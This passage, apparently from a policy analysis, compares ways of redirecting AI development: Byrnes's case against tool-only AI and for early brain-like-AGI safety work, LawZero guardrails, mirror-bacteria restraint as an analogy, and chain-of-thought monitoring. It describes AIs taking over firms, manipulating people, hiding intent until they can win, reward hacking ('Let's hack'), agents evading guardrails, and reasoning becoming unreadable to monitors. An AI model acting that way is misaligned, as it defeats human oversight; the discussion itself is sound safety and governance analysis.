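Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI, argues that this temptation makes a world of tools unstable. A single person could have AIs start a hundred thousand businesses at once, spend the profits on more chips, and use the chips to run more AIs. AIs could therefore end up founding and running almost all companies even if, as many people expect, most owners prefer to stay in charge and ask an AI for advice. A law requiring human directors would not help much, because a person could sign the papers while AIs made the decisions.

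The argument is about AI more capable than today's, since Byrnes expects people to remain better than LLMs at founding and running companies. Byrnes also doesn't forecast an economy of AI-run firms, but uses the question to argue that people will not stay in charge by default. Byrnes thinks a permanent worldwide ban is more likely than such an economy, and that AIs killing people or taking power from them is more likely still.

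How quickly tools would lose ground depends on how much more autonomous AI earns. Suppose 99 per cent of business capital stays under human direction and grows by 10 per cent a year, while autonomous AIs control the other 1 per cent and double it every year. The autonomous share would overtake the human one within eight years. If it grew by 12 per cent a year instead, overtaking would take about 255 years. Governments would have plenty of time to respond to a small advantage, but if the advantage were large, the preferences of the people directing the other 99 per cent would hardly matter.

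Aguirre's liability rule would reduce the advantage. An autonomous business would have to set money aside for the harm it might cause, and a human signature would not protect the AI's developer from paying. This works well for ordinary accidents but less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and so has too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

A cap on computing power would directly limit the number of AIs. A hundred thousand AI-run businesses would need many chips, which only a few companies make. A treaty to halt training would rely on the same fact. Byrnes doubts that such limits are feasible, mainly because future AI may need far less computing power than LLMs do. This objection is much weaker for LLM agents, since running them at scale takes data centres that are hard to hide.

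Better tools would also help. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will accept limits more readily if they can get most of AI's benefits safely, and argue that a system can design good scientific experiments just by calculating which results would be most informative. Byrnes is sceptical, because inventing a new science or building a factory takes long trial and error, which Byrnes thinks requires a system that wants to succeed. LawZero's first products are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because a guardrail has to recognise harmful plans, not invent useful ones.

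Even a successful tool could be easy to turn into an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could do this with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. An agreement would therefore have to cover how people use these systems as well as how developers build them.

Byrnes's argument is convincing against a voluntary preference for tools. It is less convincing against limits that governments enforce, but it shows that governments would have to keep enforcing them. France did not need to stop its state utility from going back to gas-graphite reactors after 1969, because the utility thought light-water reactors would be cheaper. Companies that gave up agents, by contrast, would have a reason to go back to them for as long as agents earned more than tools.

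### What a switch would now require

An agreement would have been much easier in 2020. The best-known language model then was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received. Under the 2025 paper's definition, a model like this has no goals of its own until developers train it further. A few laboratories could have agreed not to take that step. They had no mass-market chatbot to withdraw, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

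It is hard to see who would have proposed this, or why the laboratories would have accepted. Agents had not yet broken into anyone's computers, and training with human feedback looked like a way to make models safer and more helpful. Researchers had for years discussed "oracles" that would only answer questions, but nobody had worked out the design that LawZero is now pursuing. Stopping at GPT-3 would also have been unsatisfactory, because it learned by imitating people, which Bengio considers a source of danger in itself. This is a fairly clear case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to redirect before its harms are known.

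A complete switch today would need the consent of many more people. The leading developers in the United States and China would have to stop training agents and withdraw those they sell, and their customers would have to reorganise work that now depends on them. Shareholders would have to accept large losses, or taxpayers would have to cover them. Governments would have to agree on a limit to agents' autonomy and monitor data centres for breaches. Even then, they could not recall the models that people have already downloaded and can run as agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that limits would require international cooperation, "but less than one might think". That is plausible for the supply of chips, which a few companies control, but less so for the decision to give up the profits.

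The industry would also have to decide what to switch to. When France changed reactors, it could buy licences for a design already producing electricity elsewhere. Companies that gave up agents for Scientist AI would be waiting for a system that nobody has yet shown to work on a large scale. Aguirre's tools would be available sooner but would replace less of what customers now buy.

Smaller steps have become easier since 2020. Governments can point to actual incidents, and two governments have put substantial money into an alternative. By September 2026, Bengio was calling for controls like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg, *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). A government could require an independent guardrail on every powerful agent without asking any company to abandon its products, and companies might welcome a guardrail that prevented expensive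 accidents.

But a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, according to the 2025 paper, or the agent may find a way around it. Its builder therefore has to keep up with the leading companies. The C$300 million for LawZero is about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every six hours, even counting a Canadian dollar as a US dollar. LawZero could save money by adapting the companies' own models, as its short-term plan suggests, but the guardrail might then share the faults of the agents it checks.

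## Brain-like AGI: a route that has not yet been built

Nobody yet knows how to build brain-like AGI, so nobody sells it. Researchers who agreed to leave it alone would have no data centres to close and no shareholders to compensate, unlike the makers of LLM agents. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety at the non-profit Astera Institute, thinks such an agreement could stop being easy with very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that the method will go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, and perhaps almost at once.

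### Copying how the brain learns

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, mainly the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing, builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, which make food pleasant and pain unpleasant. When someone burns a hand on a hot pot, the steering part produces the pain, and the learning part works out that oven gloves would prevent it next time. Brain-like AGI would learn and plan in the same way, but programmers would replace the innate drives with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the AI.

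The brain is the main evidence that this is possible. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring, and the instructions for growing it fit in the human genome. That same design, hardly changed since people lived on the savannah, later enabled them to invent farming and computers. Byrnes infers that the cortex must learn by a fairly simple method, although neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what that method is. But the genome has about three billion letters, which leaves room for many details that engineers might have to get right.

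Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their ability from imitation. An LLM predicts the next word, and that prediction is used directly as its output. A child cannot learn to talk this way, because hearing a word does not reveal which movements of the mouth and larynx will produce it. The child has to try things and see what works. Brain-like AGI would likewise choose actions for their results, and Byrnes expects this to make it more inventive and more ruthless than an LLM.

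Whole brain emulation, the "uploading" that Bostrom discussed, would copy a particular person's brain, including that person's memories and conscience. Brain-like AGI would start without memories, and its makers could reproduce the way the cortex learns while leaving out the social instincts that make most people care about one another. Byrnes thinks this is likely, because nobody knows in detail how those instincts work and an AI could earn a lot of money without them.

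Even a pleasant-sounding drive could cause trouble. An AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity might realise that people could stop giving it interesting things to do. It would then have a reason to manipulate them, or to gain enough power that it no longer needed their permission. Byrnes argues against expecting good motives to appear without special effort, using the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop good motives.

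These examples show that kindness does not automatically come with intelligence, but not that it is hard to build in. People are evidence that a brain-like system can have it. Byrnes accepts this, and he researches how innate drives make people kind. He still put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent in early 2026, when the podcaster Liron pressed him for a number in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*.

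### Three reasons to start early

Byrnes concedes that there is a good case for waiting. Safety research will be easier when people know more about AGI, and easier still when they have working code to test. He gives three reasons to start anyway.

One is that early findings can influence which route people take. If researchers discover now that nobody can control a brain-like AI, others can put their effort into a different design before they have built much. His employer, Astera, accepts this principle. Its *AGI Program* describes some paths to AGI as probably safer than others, and Astera hopes that finding out which could shift the whole field. But researchers may not be able to find out so early. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission could not tell which reactor was best even with several designs to test. Researchers studying brain-like AGI can at least examine brains, whereas the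 car's planners had nothing comparable in 1908, but this helps only if AGI turns out to resemble a brain in the ways that matter.

Byrnes's next reason for starting now is that nobody knows how long the safety research will take. If it needs fifteen years and the new method arrives in ten, research that starts today will finish five years late, and research that waits for the method will finish fifteen years late. Byrnes guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away. He also thinks some safety approaches depend on slow work in other fields. One may require a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, which seems to be decades off.

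This reason is persuasive largely because starting costs little. The final post of Byrnes's series, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, based on figures through 2024. Byrnes thinks technical work unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1 per cent of that, or less than $1.5 million. Spending on this work could grow tenfold and still waste little money if his fears proved wrong.

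The last reason is that consensus forms slowly. Byrnes imagines a researcher who publishes a correct argument that some AGI design is unsafe and cannot be fixed. The people who most need to believe the argument have built their careers on the design, and he doubts that they would change course at once. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, and some opponents never did, so younger scientists had to replace them. A law would not avoid the problem, since politicians and regulators would also have to believe the argument.

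The biologists of 1974 acted much faster and without any proof of danger, but hardly anyone had a career that depended on recombinant DNA at the time. Their example suggests approaching people before they commit to a design. Early persuasion has to rest on something less than proof, because a demonstration that convinces sceptics may require building the dangerous system itself.

### Motives before learning methods

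Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to shape an AI's motives before anyone works out how the cortex learns. In his final post, he rates research programmes, giving the maximum five stars to discovering how human social instincts work and minus five to uncovering the details of the brain's learning methods.

Experimenters can largely study how the brain learns from rewards without studying what its reward function is. To study how a rat learns from rewards, they need only one thing it likes, such as cheese, and one it dislikes, such as an electric shock. They don't need a full list of what rats want or an explanation of why they want it. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have therefore written thousands of papers about learning from reward and almost none directly about what the brain's reward function is. He gives four stars to the equivalent work in computer science, designing reward functions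 for AI, and three to building secure test environments where a young AI could learn without escaping onto the internet.

The separation is incomplete. Byrnes also wants other scientists to check his claims about the brain, but he deducts a star from that programme's rating because parts of it come uncomfortably close to revealing how the cortex learns. Better reward functions might also make AI agents more useful, and so attract money to the route he wants to delay. Byrnes says readers should throw out the whole series if his division of the brain into two parts is badly wrong.

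He also avoids publishing detailed discussion of what a successor to LLMs would look like, and usually won't argue at length about why he expects LLMs to fall short, in case the explanation helps someone build the alternative. The physicists of 1939 faced the same choice about whether to publish their atomic data. Because he withholds his best arguments, outsiders cannot properly check his forecast.

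It also achieves little if others publish. In February 2026 Astera hired the AI researcher Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its AGI research. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised over $1 billion for the work in the coming decade and committed it to open science. That averages at least $100 million a year, more than sixty times what Byrnes's estimate implies for safety research unrelated to LLMs. Doris Tsao leads Astera's neuroscience programme, whose findings are meant to guide George's engineers. Astera also employs Byrnes and funds the research he wants done first, but it is spending much more on the research he wants done last.

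McCaleb argues that the programme is good for safety because nobody has solved the safety problems of current AI, and systems based on the brain may be more naturally aligned with how people think. Byrnes considers such claims sincere but mistaken, since the part of the brain that makes people considerate is not the part these researchers want to copy.

### Dileep George's case for adapting

George has pursued brain-inspired AI since 2005, when he co-founded Numenta. He and Byrnes agree about much of the science, and both expect AGI to come from something like the cortex's way of learning, not from LLMs. George compares LLMs to the airships of the early 1900s and his own work to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which performed badly at first but later overtook airships.

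George and Byrnes disagree about what to do next. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, George said that AGI will develop gradually, so people will notice and adapt to problems as they arise. This is how people have dealt with most technologies, and it is close to Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to find and correct. Byrnes doubts that people will find the mistakes in time or be able to correct them.

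He replies first that almost nobody watches a new method until it works very well. George's programs may lead on a benchmark or two, but few AI researchers follow them, let alone politicians. Because LLMs are already so capable, a rival would attract wide attention only when it did something they could not. By then, Byrnes thinks, it might need at most thirty more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He adds that a dangerous AI might wait until it expected to win, as officers planning a coup do, rather than make a series of feeble attempts first.

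A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this timing. The reader argues that developers will have a weak version of the new method before they have a strong one, and will probably combine it with LLMs to get useful results sooner. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Even AlphaZero, which learned such games by playing against itself, would have needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human player.

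The reader's history is a better guide than Byrnes's guess of thirty person-years, which no comparable record supports. Astera's billion dollars also shows that investors, at least, no longer ignore this kind of research. But investors who notice a promising method tend to speed it up. George's argument depends on somebody noticing the danger, and an AI that behaved well until it had the upper hand would show few signs of it.

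Byrnes's second reply is that a new method could develop faster than LLMs did. The first LLMs appeared in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, and much of the work in those five years went into building data centres and training specialists. Both would already be available for a new method. Byrnes guesses that existing chips could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. He also expects training to take weeks or months, rather than the decades a child needs, because many copies of an AI could have different experiences at once and then pool what they learned.

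The chips and skills that could serve Scientist AI could therefore move just as easily to a route with worse prospects. Some of the skills are already moving, since McCaleb is recruiting people with experience of large machine-learning systems. The chips would help less if the brain's method needed a different kind of arithmetic, a risk Hooker describes in an account of the hardware lottery. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to doubt that the method would need one. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it is likely to share a fairly recent ancestor with LLMs in the family tree of AI methods.

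The few companies that own a large share of the chips could slow the change by refusing to run the new AIs until somebody has shown how to control them. But they would face the same commercial pressure as the makers of agents.

Byrnes's third reply is to ask who "we" is when people say that "we" will stop using a dangerous AI until it is safe. He expects training a brain-like AGI to need a thousand times less computing power than the LLMs of 2022 did. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this would mean about 2 × 10²², which ten data-centre chips might manage in a few weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then build superintelligence from scratch. If there were 20,000 such groups and each had a one in ten thousand chance of breaking an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent.

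Whether an agreement can wait until after the discovery depends on how efficient the first working version is. Byrnes's figure is untested and based on opinions about what the brain computes. The reader who replied to him expects early versions to waste so much computing power that for more than a year only the owners of very large clusters could build one. In that case "we" would be a few companies and their governments, and an agreement made after the discovery might work. If Byrnes is right about efficiency, the agreement has to be made before the discovery.

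### Choosing a route when many groups are working

Before the discovery, an agreement can do some good even if many groups refuse to join. Suppose n groups are looking for the cortex's method and each has a chance p of finding it in any year. The chance that T years pass without a discovery is

(1 − p)^(nT).

If twenty groups each had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of finding the method, one of them would find it after about ten years on average. If half the groups stopped, the average wait would be about twenty years, and the chance of a decade passing without a discovery would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. Byrnes wants to delay the discovery only until safety research is finished, and ten extra years might be enough.

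Research groups publish their work, so one group's partial result improves everyone's chances. Even an agreement that limited only publication would therefore slow the search. On the other hand, the groups most willing to stop may be the least likely to succeed.

Any such agreement would probably have to be voluntary. At this stage, researchers are trying out small models and posting the results, and Byrnes considers even discussing regulation of that work a waste of time. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. Scientists would have to persuade one another, as they did over mirror bacteria, which are synthetic organisms that nobody has yet made.

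Persuasion has not gone well so far. Byrnes publicly asked George to work on motives first and offered to help, but George went on to lead a programme that does the opposite. George had been an unusually promising person to ask, because he already agreed with Byrnes about the cortex and had no LLM products to defend.

Campaigns against LLMs may make matters worse, because researchers who want to replace LLMs can tell the campaigners that they dislike LLMs too and present their own work as the safe alternative. An agreement that only named the route to leave could therefore send people and money to a more dangerous one. It would also have to specify which route to take instead, and Byrnes and Astera disagree about that.

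### The forecast about language models

Much of Byrnes's concern rests on a forecast that LLMs will never become AGI. His 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* argued that ten or twenty years is enough for a barely developed technique to mature. By early 2026 he had stopped using the word "plateau" for his view, since LLMs might keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He told Liron that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what LLMs could do.

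Byrnes still sees a limit on what LLMs can learn. People have spent thousands of years building new concepts on top of older ones without outside teachers. He thinks millions of LLMs sealed in a box for as long would not invent science, because they can hold only a limited amount of new material in context and do not keep updating their weights as they learn.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, published in mid-2026, Byrnes defends a related claim. RL, or reinforcement learning, is the stage of training that uses rewards. Predicting text gives a model something to learn from every word, whereas a reward may come only after thousands of words and show little more than whether the model succeeded. Byrnes also cites a study in which the answers that RL-trained models gave on their first attempt usually appeared among a thousand attempts by the original model. Picking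 one answer from a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no choices, which is little compared with what the model learned from text, but it can turn a system that is almost always wrong into one that people can rely on.

By December 2026, LLM agents were solving problems well beyond familiar ones. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

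In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large prize. A proof made with AI settled the problem in November 2026. The proof makes his claim that LLMs struggle far from their training data much harder to defend, though it doesn't contradict his point about hidden ideas.

The forecast is still defensible in a narrower form, because even an original proof is a task with a definite end, while Byrnes is talking about learning that continues for years. His other test is whether an AI can found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Both tests are fair, but they are much harder than the ones LLMs seemed likely to fail a few years ago, and successes on easier tasks should lower anyone's confidence that LLMs will fail these two.

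If LLMs do reach AGI, the argument about brain-like AGI becomes much less urgent, but the three reasons for starting early still hold because they apply to any route whose safety is uncertain. Part of the argument about motives would also still apply. An LLM that kept learning in a field nobody had written about would have no human text to imitate. Byrnes expects that its training would instead keep the weight changes that led to good results. The longer this went on, the more the ruthlessness he fears in brain-like AGI would replace what the LLM had learned from people. Developers could test for that change with systems they already have, which is an advantage over studying a design that does not exist.

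LLMs might also discover the brain's method themselves. Byrnes expects human researchers to discover it with help from LLMs, but if LLM agents did most of the research, persuading neuroscientists to stop would achieve much less. The few companies with the strongest agents could instead bar their agents from this research, and far fewer people would have to agree. That rule would work only until models that anyone can download could do the same research.

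## Mirror bacteria: a route scientists chose not to take

Byrnes could not persuade George to put off research on how the brain learns. Biologists have had more success at this kind of persuasion. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and almost all the scientists who once wanted to make them have agreed not to.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, might not recognise it, so it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

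### The warning in *Science*

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and the United States, and two were Nobel laureates. Most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

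Some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The article doesn't name them, but one signatory, the geneticist George Church, had promoted mirror life in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and Regis thought mirror life would be safe to experiment with because it would not interact with other organisms. The 2024 article treats much the same property as a danger, because little would keep an organism in check if predators and immune systems could not deal with it.

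The authors judged that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the work, perhaps with help from AI. Both figures are rough because nobody has done comparable work, but a single very rich donor could afford the lower one.

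The article recommended that institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they would not support it. It also recommended preventing production of a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome. It proposed no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful medicines.

Adamala and colleagues did not think strict guidelines, like those the Asilomar scientists set for recombinant DNA in 1975, would make mirror bacteria safe. Laboratories have accidents, and even if someone made a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside the lab, others could copy the method or remove the safeguards. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, conclude that prevention has to come before the first organism exists. They expect few reliable warning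 signs and think containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) cites a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody assessed the risks thoroughly until mirror life began to look possible. Scientists would have given up almost nothing by stopping in the 1990s, but the danger was so remote that funders had little reason to act.

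### Statements, but few rules

Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned the projects that Ireland describes. By 2025, two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Adamala said in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* that almost everyone in the small community that had been interested agreed not to try.

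Support spread quickly beyond that community. In February 2025, after meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for governments to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible, as United Nations University reports.

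In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created". Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) also called for national and international frameworks to guard against them. Neither organisation can commit its government, but their agreement suggests that the United States and China could agree on this subject despite their rivalry.

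None of these statements is binding. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life.

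Governments have moved slowly. The British government has committed to working on the risks, including through international discussions, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). An international group, whose co-chairs include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, is drafting policy recommendations (Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to start on legislation and treaties, because both take a long time.

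### The dispute over useful molecules

Most of the remaining disagreement is about research that stops short of a living organism. The body breaks down mirror-image proteins more slowly than ordinary ones, so drugs made from them might last longer and provoke weaker immune reactions. Chemists can already make such molecules without living cells, but the process could be easier.

One proposed improvement is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome might make mirror-image drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring mirror life closer. WHO reports that some scientists consider making one a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another thought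 it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk, and a third said that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism anyway.

More evidence may not settle this. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, whose authors advised the US government on biosecurity, reports that in earlier debates about experiments with pathogens that could cause pandemics, well-informed people often could not agree because they valued the risks and benefits differently. Cuéllar and colleagues add that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help others create mirror bacteria.

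A ban on all mirror molecules would therefore sacrifice useful medicine, but the *Science* paper did not call for one. Under a narrower rule against mirror ribosomes, chemists could keep making mirror-image drugs by existing methods, and patients would lose only the drugs that a mirror ribosome would have made practical or affordable. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, argues for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks. Narrow rules are easier to accept, but regulators have to identify the important steps in advance and revise the rules as scientists find other methods.

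### What made it cheap to stop

Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. By January 1946, when six countries proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used the bomb and other countries did not want to give up the chance of having one. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria when few groups were working towards them and nobody had a product to sell. The organisms also seem to offer little strategic advantage, since an attacker could not keep them from spreading to its own population.

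The financial side of this can be put in a formula. A group that gives up a project loses roughly

p(V − S) / (1 + r)^T,

where p is its chance of success, V is what success would be worth to the group, S is what it could get from the best substitute, T is the number of years until success, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts later gains.

Suppose mirror bacteria would be worth $1 billion more to a company than the substitutes. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of making them in 20 years and discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, giving up the plan costs it about $15 million. If success were two years away and 80 per cent likely, giving up would cost about $660 million, even though the bacteria would be worth no more.

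For mirror bacteria, V − S is probably small. Their clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. WHO also mentions using the bacteria themselves in treatments, but doubts that this would work well, given the difficulties of using natural bacteria this way. Better chemical methods would raise S and make mirror bacteria even less attractive.

### An agreement that nobody has tested

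The increase from $15 million to $660 million is a reason to be cautious about the biologists' success. They gave up a distant goal, and nobody has yet had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may still try to make one, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks or imagine a controllable weapon. The claim that nobody is trying now also depends on what scientists know about one another's work, so a secret project could go unnoticed.

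Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and policymakers often thought at first that self-regulation might be enough. After RAND took them through scenarios such as political tension leading a country to seek a new biological weapon, many of them decided current rules were inadequate.

Even so, early restraint can help prevent the harder test. If funders keep refusing to pay for this work, fewer researchers will acquire the necessary skills and mirror bacteria will remain a distant prospect. Restraint protects less against advances that scientists make for other reasons, such as building synthetic cells or improving mirror-image drugs.

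The danger is also partly untested. According to the record of a British government meeting, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, many of the risks will remain unknown unless someone creates mirror life. But researchers can learn something without creating it. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, while the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Fady wants laboratories to check this, and says the proposed experiments would not bring mirror life closer. Since the moratorium he wants would have few drawbacks, it need not wait for the results.

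### The same conditions in AGI research

**Few groups.** LLM agents clearly fail this condition. Brain-like AGI partly meets it, because few AI researchers follow work like George's. But many neuroscientists study how the brain learns, and one of them could supply the missing idea without wanting to build AGI, much as research on synthetic cells could help someone make mirror life. An agreement among those who openly seek brain-like AGI would leave these neuroscientists free to continue.

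Brain-like AGI has no product or revenue either, but a route without revenue is cheap to leave only if people also expect little from it in the future. The expected value of brain-like AGI is much larger than that of mirror bacteria. If AGI would be worth $1 trillion more to a company than the substitutes, then with the same 10 per cent chance of success in 20 years, giving it up would cost about $15 billion. Large sums are already going into the research. Astera's programme alone has a bigger budget than the amount Cuéllar and colleagues thought might speed up the creation of mirror bacteria.

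**A long lead time.** Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years overlaps with the biologists' range for mirror life, and both estimates could prove too long if AI speeds up research. A mirror bacterium would still require difficult laboratory work and specialised materials, whose sale governments could monitor. But someone who discovered the brain's method might be able to use it immediately on existing chips.

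**Agreement about the danger.** Some of the people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria helped write the warning against them. In AGI research, the people leading Astera's work on brain-like systems do not share Byrnes's fears. Governments also disagree less about mirror life than about AGI, because mirror life seems to offer none of them an advantage. But a country that gave up a promising route to AGI would worry that its rivals had not.

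Mirror bacteria give an agreement a clear target, since people can agree not to make a self-replicating mirror organism even while they argue about mirror ribosomes. An agreement against brain-like AGI is much harder to write because nobody knows which learning method it would use. Signatories would need some description of the method to know what they had promised not to do, and Byrnes thinks publishing one is risky.

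**Other ways to get the benefits.** LLMs, or a working Scientist AI, might provide much of what people want from brain-like AGI. Whether they would be good enough depends on whether Byrnes is right that LLMs will never become AGI. If he is wrong, developers would lose little by giving up the brain-like route, but they would also have less reason to pursue it. If he is right, brain-like AGI could do valuable things that LLMs cannot, and developers would lose a lot by giving it up. Researchers can reduce that loss by improving the substitutes, as chemists are doing with mirror molecules.

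## Readable reasoning: a choice within the present route

Companies that keep building LLM agents can still choose how those agents reason. Today's leading models work through a hard problem by writing text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. People or another AI can check this text for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Developers could instead use latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read. Companies would give up much less under an agreement to avoid latent reasoning than under an agreement to give up agents, because they could keep their products, data centres and customers.

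### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token up through a stack of layers. Each layer builds on the results of the layer below. After the top layer, the model picks the next token, and the process starts again from the bottom. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes them down as text.

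This limits what a model can do without writing. Suppose it has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of an argument. If a problem takes 1,000 steps and each step depends on the one before, the model must write down an intermediate result at least nine times. A person multiplying two long numbers needs paper for much the same reason.

Latent reasoning would remove the limit by sending the internal numbers straight back to the bottom of the stack. It could also carry more information. A model that picks each token from 100,000 possibilities passes on at most 17 bits at a time, while 10,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each could hold 160,000 bits. A network might use only a small part of that capacity, but even that could make reasoning faster and cheaper.

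Developers can also go partway with recurrent depth, in which they run the text through the same layers several times before the model picks a token. Two passes through the 100 layers would cut the nine written results to four, and ten passes would cut them to none.

### The warning of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new opportunity for AI safety that developers could easily lose. Its 41 authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent groups such as Apollo Research and METR. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

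The paper gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. A model has to write out its reasoning to finish hard tasks, and it often does so on easier tasks too. Korbak and colleagues trust the first reason more, because later training could change what models do on easier tasks. They think the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning. Models also tend to plan in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

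OpenAI had already tried this in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model monitor the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this could catch cheating far more effectively than monitoring only actions and answers, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

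Monitoring a model's reasoning works partly because companies reward only the final result in training, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues list several ways to lose this advantage. If companies do much more training on results alone, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand it. Developers may start grading the reasoning itself, perhaps to make it shorter or more polite, which could teach the model to make it look good. Grading only the answers may have a weaker form of this effect, because the same network produces both. New architectures may make written reasoning unnecessary.

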